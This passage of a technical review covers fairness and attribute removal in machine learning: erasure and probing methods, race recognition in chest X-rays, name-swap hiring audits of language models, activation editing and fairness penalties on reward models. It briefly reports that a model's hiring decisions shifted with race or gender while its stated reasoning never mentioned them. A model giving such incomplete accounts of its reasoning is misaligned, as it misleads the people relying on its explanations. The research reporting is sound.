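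Erasing an attribute can also make predictions less fair. Mogharabin and colleagues found that LEACE increased the average gap in true positive rates between groups of tweet authors from 17.5 to 18.6 percentage points, while KINDER reduced it to 14.1. On hospital records, a kernel-based erasure method raised the combined measure of race gaps from 23.2 to 46.2.

### An encoded attribute may go unused

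A probe measures what someone could extract from Z, but the predictor may not use that information. For example, a linear predictor can give zero weight to the direction in Z along which men and women differ.

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses the attribute by removing it from Z and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, the researcher concludes that the model was using the attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because removal can also damage features the task needs.

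Suppose Z has two features: g, which is positive for men and negative for women, and m, which is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses.

| Person | Original (g, m) | After one round of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeon | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of g alone identifies gender perfectly. But a probe trained to separate men and women by the widest margin uses g + m, because profession helps separate the male surgeon from the female nurse, the two people closest to the boundary. This widens the margin from 1 to about 1.4.

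Iterative nullspace projection removes the direction the probe uses. This gives the male surgeon and the female nurse identical representations, so even a retrained classifier cannot distinguish their professions. The projection also changes the profession feature from m to (m − g)/2. A classifier that used only this feature previously ignored gender but now depends on it. A second round would remove the one remaining direction and leave everyone at (0, 0).

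Kumar and colleagues proved more general versions of this result. They also proved that adversarial training can select a representation that contains the attribute over one that does not, even when the adversary is equally accurate on both.

To test the problem in practice, researchers trained "clean" classifiers on data with only one value of the attribute, such as tweets from one gender, so that using the attribute would not help predict the label. Projection should have left these classifiers' predictions unchanged. But when the attribute and the label were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy on tweets eventually fell below 60%, whether the attribute was gender or race. Amnesic probing would wrongly have indicated that the classifiers used it.

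Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used synthetic sentences in which they could change the attribute, in this case sentence length, and measure the effect on a classifier's predictions. In one test, at the point where accuracy began to fall, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before removal.

For real data, they propose a *spuriousness score* based on the people who go against the correlation. If most men in the data have a positive label and most women a negative one, these are the women with a positive label and the men with a negative one. The score is

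|1 − (model's accuracy on these people) / (clean classifier's accuracy on them)|.

If the model is right for 60% of them and the clean classifier for 80%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce this score on tweets, for either gender or race. In another experiment, where the attribute was negation words, adversarial training made a clean classifier start to rely on those words.

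Simai and colleagues' decoder could provide a more direct test. It takes A as a separate input, so a researcher could encode a woman's biography, decode it once as female and once as male, and compare the predictions. The comparison is valid only if the decoder changes nothing but gender. Their proof that it does so assumes perfect reconstruction and independence, along with a further technical condition.

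### Reaching parity by recognising gender

A network can also equalise its decisions by using the attribute more. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, penalising the gap in positive predictions between groups but not the information about the attribute in Z. They used 72 pairs of target and protected attributes and 12 penalty strengths, then trained a linear probe on each network's last layer.

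In 71 of the 72 pairs, the attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict the label "attractive", the probe's accuracy at predicting gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

Lipton and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this when they proved that the most accurate way to limit the parity gap is to use a different threshold for each group. A network that isn't given gender can produce a similar effect by inferring gender from the photograph and raising one group's scores.

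To test whether the networks did so, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with two outputs, f for the task and g for gender. They found weights for which the sign of

f + a₁g + a₂

reproduced a parity-trained network's decisions about as closely as retraining that network from a different random start. They then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other gender. With the strongest penalties, about 30% of the decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they only retrained the network.

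This is good evidence that inferred gender affected many decisions, but it does not identify which people the original network treated differently. The swap changes one number in an approximation of that network, not the person's appearance in the photograph. The evidence is weaker for predicting smiles, where the penalty reduced the parity gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points and few decisions changed after the swap.

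Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that remove the attribute from Z. They do not expect the same result for those methods, at least in the final layer, but leave open whether the methods use the attribute in earlier layers. Balunović and colleagues designed fair normalizing flows, which explicitly use the attribute A to select each person's encoder. Two people with the same input but different genders can therefore receive different representations and decisions, even if no probe can recover gender from Z.

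## Medical imaging: when the training data and the clinic differ

A medical scan may reveal a patient's race and sex even though it has no separate field for either that a developer could delete. Several hospitals have released large collections of chest X-rays with patients' recorded race and sex, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's data and test it on another's. This has made imaging the main test of invariance on real data. Many imaging models are already in use. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

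This research began with concern about underdiagnosis, where a model wrongly reports that a sick patient is healthy and the patient goes untreated. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed Black and female patients more often. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later found the same pattern in a much larger model trained on images and text. Across five public datasets, the model's gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists.

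### Recognising race from a scan

One possible cause is that models recognise a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally think is impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.96 to 0.98 at other hospitals. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

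Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, made little difference, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. However, the AUROC was only 0.75 when the training data had equal disease distributions. Disease may therefore account for more of the signal than the diagnoses alone suggest, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

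Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make imaging models "colorblind", but they degraded the images and did not try training a model with an invariance penalty. They also suggest that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments did not measure this. Even if a network can be trained to detect race from a scan, a network trained to detect disease may ignore that information.

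### Whether disease models use race

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained networks on two datasets, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston, to detect 14 conditions. They used one threshold for all patients and resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease.

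The table shows the percentage of sick patients the models missed. For the label "no finding", a miss means the model called a sick patient healthy. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it means the model did not detect the fluid.

| Label | Dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
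| No finding | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion | CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

Resampling removed most of the gap for "no finding", so that gap came largely from differences in the patients' ages and diseases. It is still harmful, because the Black patients who actually came to the Boston hospital would still have been more likely to be told they were healthy when they were sick. Resampling hardly changed the gap for pleural effusion. At each hospital, models trained there had similar gaps to models trained at the other, so the gaps seem to depend more on the test patients than on the training data.

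Glocker and colleagues also trained probes to recover race from several networks on CheXpert. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
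| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. But probes recovered race from it as easily as from the disease model. A successful probe on a disease model is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses race.

Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Training on race and sex did not improve its detection of disease, though the extra labels would not help a network that could already infer both. They also looked for the directions along which the network's representations varied most. The first mainly separated the sexes, the second separated sick from healthy patients, and the third and fourth separated racial groups. The network therefore represented disease and race largely separately. Statistical tests still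 linked race to some of the disease models' outputs, including the score for pleural effusion in Black patients, where a gap remained after resampling.

### Three sources of bias

To predict whether removing an attribute will help, a developer has to know how the attribute became associated with the label. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, separate the disease D that a patient actually has from the label Y in the records. They also divide the image into S, the signs of disease, and M, the markers of the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, S could be the lesion and M the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if M says nothing more about the label once S is known:

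Y ⊥ M | S.

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition. The last column of the table shows how Jones and colleagues later created each one in their experiments.

| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example | Change to one group's positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Doctors diagnose one group later, when the disease is more severe | Made half of the images less sharp |
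| Prevalence | How common the disease is | More of the men in the dataset are sick | Removed half of the cases |
| Annotation | How doctors label the same disease | Hospitals with different patients use different diagnostic practices | Relabelled half of the cases as negative |

Jones and colleagues then ask whether an invariant representation can have two properties. It is *effective* if it removes information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept. It is *harmless* if it retains everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data. They argue that no representation can be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution:

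1. M depends on the attribute, so an invariant representation can use only S.
2. Ordinary training uses only what helps to predict the label. If the training data are unbiased, it ignores M, and the penalty has nothing to remove. An effective penalty therefore requires biased training data.
3. The information in the image about the label is I(Y; S, M) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; M | S). A representation that uses only S loses the second term, so it is harmless only if that term is zero, which means the test data are unbiased.

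The same distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased, so the two properties conflict.

The first step is not true in general, because a representation can use M and still be independent of the attribute, as in the two-coordinate example that Balunović and colleagues used against adversarial training. The second step also has a gap, because if a disease is more common in one group, its signs carry information about the group, and a penalty can remove that information even from a model that ignores M.

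The conclusion is safer when base rates differ and the scan reveals the group, because the same average predicted risk cannot then be right for both groups. But Jones and colleagues allow that, in practice, a penalty could help when there is too little data, by discouraging the model from picking up useless features, as it may in ordinary training.

### Training on biased data and testing on clean data

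The proof does not establish whether invariance helps when the bias is absent from the test data. Jones and colleagues hypothesized that this depends on the source of the bias and on *subgroup separability*, meaning how accurately a network can be trained to predict the attribute from the images.

They tested both on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and images of the retina. The five datasets gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute (sex, race, age or skin type). For each combination, they trained models on the original data and on three versions altered as in the table above. The changes always affected the same group for a given attribute (women, non-White patients, people over 60 or people with darker skin). They did not alter the test data. On each version, they compared ordinary training with a marginal and a class-conditional adversarial method, using five random seeds,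 for 660 runs in total.

When the training data were also unaltered, the marginal adversary never noticeably improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it. When the training data were biased, it helped only the disadvantaged group, and only if the bias was in presentation and separability was high. It brought little benefit when the bias was in prevalence or annotation. When separability was low, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

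Jones and colleagues suggest that when an attribute is easy to detect, an adversary can remove it without disturbing the features needed for diagnosis. When it is hard to detect, the features that reveal it may overlap with signs of disease. Ordinary models are also more likely to rely on an attribute they can detect easily, so there is more for invariance to correct.

The result for annotation is discouraging because faulty labels are one of the main arguments for demographic parity. A likely reason for this result is that the training loss still penalizes the model for identifying a sick patient who was recorded as healthy.

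An advantage of these experiments is that the researchers knew exactly what bias they had added. But they had to treat the original datasets as unbiased, and real hospital records may contain misdiagnoses that affect some groups more than others. They also used the adversary's own accuracy to check whether group information had been removed, instead of training a new probe. The experiments therefore show what a popular method does, but provide less evidence about exact invariance.

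### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used real differences between hospitals instead. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect four labels. The models varied in training method, of which there were six, and in demographic attribute, which was race, sex, age, or race and sex combined. They then tested the models on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

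At the original hospital, models that encoded more about an attribute usually had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Adversarial training and a method that focuses on the worst-off group could close the gaps with little loss of AUROC. In Parikh and colleagues' chest X-ray runs, class-conditional penalties also narrowed gaps with little loss of performance on data from a single hospital. But among Yang and colleagues' models for "no finding", those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

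Fairness often did not transfer to other hospitals, although overall accuracy usually did. Yang and colleagues compared the models' fairness gaps at the original hospital with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of label and attribute. In five, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model, trained at Stanford to predict "no finding", had almost no gap between the sexes there. In Boston it had a gap of 3.2 percentage points, because the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

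A developer who has data from only one hospital therefore can't rely on the smallest gap there when choosing a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose, considering only models whose AUROC was close to the best ordinary model's. Choosing the model from which a probe could recover the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, a marginal adversary gave the smallest average gaps.

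This is the best evidence that removing demographic information can help in practice, but the evidence for race is weaker than it looks. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so every test of race at a new hospital used the same hospital. The averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, which are far from independent. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which no rank test on 42 cases could produce. The calculation seems to treat 1,000 random resamples of those cases as separate evidence.

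The findings conflict less with those of Jones and colleagues than they first appear to. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy within each group, while Yang and colleagues measured gaps between groups, which levelling down can also narrow. Yang and colleagues tried 12 settings for each combination of method, label and attribute, while Jones and colleagues used one setting per method for all their datasets. Race is also easy to recognise in chest X-rays, so these images have the high separability that Jones and colleagues found favourable.

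What changes between hospitals probably matters more. If racial groups differ in how sick they are on arrival at one hospital but not at the next, a model that ignores race will avoid a mistake at the second hospital. If the same difference exists at both, ignoring race will discard useful information. Yang and colleagues found that both disease rates and images changed between sites, so their averages combine these cases. To separate them, researchers would need to apply the same penalties to models from several hospitals that record race, and report each group's error rates and calibration as well as the gap between groups.

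### Image acquisition and the shared threshold

Some group differences may come from how staff take the image. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff often use a portable machine, and the beam passes from front to back. Lotter showed in 2024 that such technical factors help models recognise race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the view (the direction of the beam) as one of the major contributors.

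In the data used by *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' X-rays were front-to-back, compared with 72.1% for Asian, 68.9% for Black and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. These differences are too small to explain how networks recognise race, since using the view alone to distinguish White from Black patients would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. But they can affect error rates. If sick patients had the same mix of views as their racial group overall, a model that missed 10% of them on front-to-back images and 30% on other images would miss 14.8% of sick White patients and 16.2% of sick Black patients, even though its miss rate for each view was the same for both groups.

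Lotter reduced the gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view. In the example, thresholds that missed 15% of sick patients on each view would eliminate the gap. The hospital could use these thresholds without knowing anyone's race or having the developer change the representation.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that thresholds matter. The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models by training simple classifiers on features from nine existing networks, and compared racial groups separately within the Boston and Stanford hospitals. None of the models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. At a shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at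 one hospital (median difference 12 percentage points) and in 54 at the other (median 6).

The same pattern appeared in 299 further models. Some used features from networks that Lotfinia and colleagues had trained on racially balanced data, and others used features from a network with random weights. The random network had learned nothing about race or disease, so a learned racial shortcut can't be the only explanation. The groups' images must differ in ways that shift the scores. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the most missed disease, as expected if its scores were lower overall. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing them would remove the differences.

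Sutariya and Petersen instead changed the images. They trained models in Boston and tested them there and at Stanford. One method, masking, blacked out everything outside the lungs. Another cropped the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and a third enhanced local contrast. The last column shows the average difference between racial groups in diagnostic AUROC.

| Method | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUROC, Stanford | Racial difference, Stanford |
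|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to recover at Stanford with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The benefit was small and did not appear in Boston. The table also gives little support to the idea that models are fairer when they encode less about race. Masking hid race best but left the racial difference unchanged, while enhancing contrast reduced the difference slightly without hiding race. Small differences like these may also be due to chance, because estimated gaps tend to be above zero even when a model works equally well for every group.

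### When a group difference is physiology

Some diagnoses depend on differences between groups. Women's hearts are smaller than men's on average. Suppose a heart chamber counts as enlarged above 58 mm in men and above 52 mm in women. A measurement of 55 mm is normal for a man but a warning sign for a woman. A model given only the measurement has to treat both patients alike, so it will either miss disease in women or raise false alarms in men.

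An invariant representation could still work here if it recorded how far each measurement was from the limit for the patient's sex. Calculating this distance requires the patient's sex, but the distances can have the same distribution in both sexes if enlargement is equally common and severe in both. A penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find this representation, because one that discards part of the measurement could also satisfy the penalty.

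Testing a model at another hospital can help show whether it relies on physiology or on shortcuts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* trained models to predict age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other institutions, as expected from known differences in the heart's structure. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

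This test is not enough on its own, because hospitals can share imaging practices. Gichoya and colleagues' predictions of race from X-rays carried over almost perfectly to other hospitals, and they inferred that the networks did not depend on local differences in how staff take images. But if hospitals everywhere use portable machines more often for one group, a shortcut based on the X-ray view will also carry over. A developer can check for such a shortcut by comparing groups within the same view, age range and hospital.

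A difference that survives these comparisons may still have more than one explanation. *RadDiff* (2026), a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, mostly described Asian patients' images as more normal than White patients'. The paper attributes this to misleading cues like those Lotter found, but the Asian patients in the data may also have been healthier.

Race raises a further problem because it can be linked to disease through income, housing or access to care. Yang and colleagues point out that such links may vary between places and over time. A model that has learned one in Boston may be accurate for patients there but not for patients of the same race in another city. Yang and colleagues argue that when an attribute causes disease, a model should depend on it only as much as the true causal effect justifies, and that those who deploy the model should decide whether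 it may use race as a proxy for social causes.

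## Language models: paired prompts, internal edits and training

The text that language models process may state a person's gender or race, imply it with a name or pronoun, or only hint at it. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can remove these attributes from text the way a lender can delete a column from a table. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so has an easy time on a trip to South America. Replacing "in Portugal" with "in a country" would hide her origin but also remove the hint that she visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

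Researchers therefore usually test how a model responds to the attribute. In a *paired-prompt audit*, they give the model two prompts that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a stated group, and compare the answers. The method comes from experiments in which economists sent employers matched résumés.

### How often a name changes the decision

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of applicants. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They showed each model one applicant at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Further pairs varied gender.

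Let n₁ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the white applicant, and n₂ the number in which it accepts only the Black applicant. Among n pairs,

gap in acceptance rates = (n₁ − n₂)/n,

share of decisions that flip = (n₁ + n₂)/n.

| Model | Gap (positive favours white applicants) | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
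| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different decisions five times as often as you would expect from its gap, because most of the flips cancelled out. Some of these flips may be unrelated to race, since a model can react to a particular name for other reasons. Comparing decisions between two white names, and between two Black names, would show how often that happens.

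GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white applicants and the only one that favoured men (by 1.9 points). Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and four had no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either attribute. Gao and colleagues suggest that, after the initial training on text, companies changed how they train models to behave. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023 and did not examine anyone's training methods.

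### Realistic details and conflicting results

Gao and colleagues gave the models each employer's name and location but no description of the company. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that such details can affect the results. They gave real information-technology résumés to several commercial and open models, changed only the names, and added one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

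They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was about 12 points, but gaps reached 15 with some individual instructions. All the gaps that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

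Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page were responsible, but removing those phrases made little difference. They did not find out why the extra details had this effect.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such unstated influences in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The search varies one feature of the input at a time and reports the features that significantly change decisions but are not mentioned in the model's reasoning.

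Other audits found different patterns. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which covered hiring, lending and medical triage, none of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that switching between ratings and rankings in that audit changed the results nearly as much as changing the names did. It also cites an audit with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names, and another in which models gave Black women the least favourable advice.

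Which groups models favor can also depend on the country. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare or score their résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the differences, and increased them in some models.

A single model can favour women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and rated the women as more qualified. But most recommended lower pay for women, with a gap that averaged less than 3 cents on the dollar across industries. Neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity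 and inclusion reliably reduced the differences.

An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit that used another prompt, and must test the exact prompt and question it will use. Having a person make the final decision may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. Participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time.

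### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions not to discriminate were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representations. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). They used a method called *affine concept editing*, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic prompts about people from each group, and average the activations at each layer. Call the two averages r₁ and r₂.
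2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, m = (r₁·u + r₂·u)/2.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − m)u.

The fourth step subtracts one such correction for race and one for gender at every token and every layer. With a single direction, u, every activation ends up with the same component, m, along u.

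Moving activations to the midpoint changes them less than setting this component to zero. If the groups average 40 and 42 along u, the midpoint edit moves a typical activation by about 1, while setting the component to zero would move it by about 41. In early tests, setting it to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that these models were sensitive because their activations are unusually large.

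Unlike LEACE, the edit does not remove all linear information about the attribute. Suppose the group averages differ by (2, 2) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The second step then gives a direction proportional to (2, 1), and the edited averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8). A linear probe could use this difference to distinguish the groups. Karvonen and Marks were trying to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, which may not require removing all information about them.

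The edit worked well on that measure. Gaps in interview rates were usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in tests that combined company details with the instruction to accept only the top 10%. Where there was no gap before the edit, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The loss in general ability, measured by the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, varied between models.

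| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% |

The edit also reduced gaps when a college was the only clue to an applicant's race. Without it, the models favoured résumés that listed an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those that listed Georgetown or Emory. The directions used in the edit came from prompts that had nothing to do with colleges, so the reduction is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to prestige, unless they represent the two in overlapping directions.

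Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, because the method requires access to a model's activations. An employer that uses a commercial model through an online service would need the provider to make the edit. The audit also had no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the edited models chose better candidates. The reported gaps are averages, so decisions that flip in opposite directions can cancel out.

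### Penalties on the reward model

A developer can also try to prevent such differences during training. Many language models learn from a reward model, which itself learns from people's choices between two answers. If the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the usual assumption is that

Pr(a person prefers the first answer) = 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

If people's choices reflect prejudice, the reward model may learn it and pass it on. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, addressed this by applying the MMD penalty of Veitch and colleagues to the reward model. They sorted conversations into 60 groups according to the demographic terms they contained, and minimised

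preference loss + λ × sum of the MMDs between each pair of groups' rewards.

This enforces marginal independence between the reward and the group. Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance but acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for it. The penalty does not compare two versions of the same conversation. For example, if conversations that mention one group are more often about illness, the penalty still pushes their rewards towards the same distribution as those of other conversations.

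They also tested a class-conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the answers people chose and those they rejected. They used each reward model to train Llama-3 8B and tested the resulting models on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The prompts either stated the attribute or implied it, for example with a name. The table shows how strongly each attribute affected the decision, with 0 meaning no effect.

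| Training | Gender, stated | Race, stated | Gender, implied | Race, implied | Age, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |
| Class-conditional penalty | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the marginal penalty halved the average effect of implied attributes, from 0.224 to 0.107. Almost two-thirds of that reduction came from age. The effect of implied race hardly changed, and the effect of implied gender was larger with the class-conditional penalty than with the ordinary reward model. The table has no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The penalty had little effect on how often another language model picked the trained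 model's answers to ordinary questions as better.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put explicit limits on the differences between groups. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model while adjusting the weight on each limit, raising it when the model exceeds the limit. It offers three kinds of constraint, whose names can mislead:

- *Demographic parity* requires the average probability that the reward model assigns to people's actual choices to be the same in every group. This is closer to equal accuracy than to equal rates of a favourable decision.
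- *Equalized odds* requires the same among cases where the reward model's own ranking was right, and among cases where it was wrong. The usual definition compares people with the same true label.
- *Counterfactual fairness* requires equal averages among people who share an attribute that the developer allows the model to use, such as age. This compares groups and never asks what would happen if one person's gender were different.

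Choi and colleagues state a theorem that a language model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. Their proof sketch assumes that a fairer reward model can't lead to a less fair language model. This is doubtful, because a reward model could match people's choices equally often for men and women and still reward different kinds of advice for each.

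A second result bounds how much fairness a language model can lose during reinforcement learning. The gap between groups can grow by at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The bound is useful only when training changes the model very little, because at a D of 0.5 it already allows the gap to grow by 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

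In the benchmark tests, Choi and colleagues used the constrained reward models to choose between existing answers. One test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model relies on a stereotype instead. With the parity constraint, Gemma-2-2B's bias score on those questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and accuracy hardly changed. Scores for two other small models fell by less. The researchers compared these results with those of the original language model, not an unconstrained reward model, so training on people's preferences may account for some of the improvement.

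### Why reinforcement learning widened the gaps

Demir and colleagues compared answers to matched prompts directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that didn't refer to people, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt (16 here), scores them with the reward model, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

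This ordinary training made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. To find out why, Demir and colleagues scored the same answers under both versions of a prompt. They used only answers without racial or gendered words, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

| Comparison | Average gain from the white or male prompt | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
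|---|---|---|---|
| White instead of Black | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male instead of female | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

GRPO cancels the constant preference of about 0.24 for white and male prompts because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

The last two columns show a second effect, which does not cancel. Answers gained more from the white prompt if the model had written them for that prompt. Half the difference between the columns (about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender) is a bonus for matching an answer to the group in the prompt. GRPO therefore rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group, even when the group is irrelevant to the question.

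### Four ways to link the prompts

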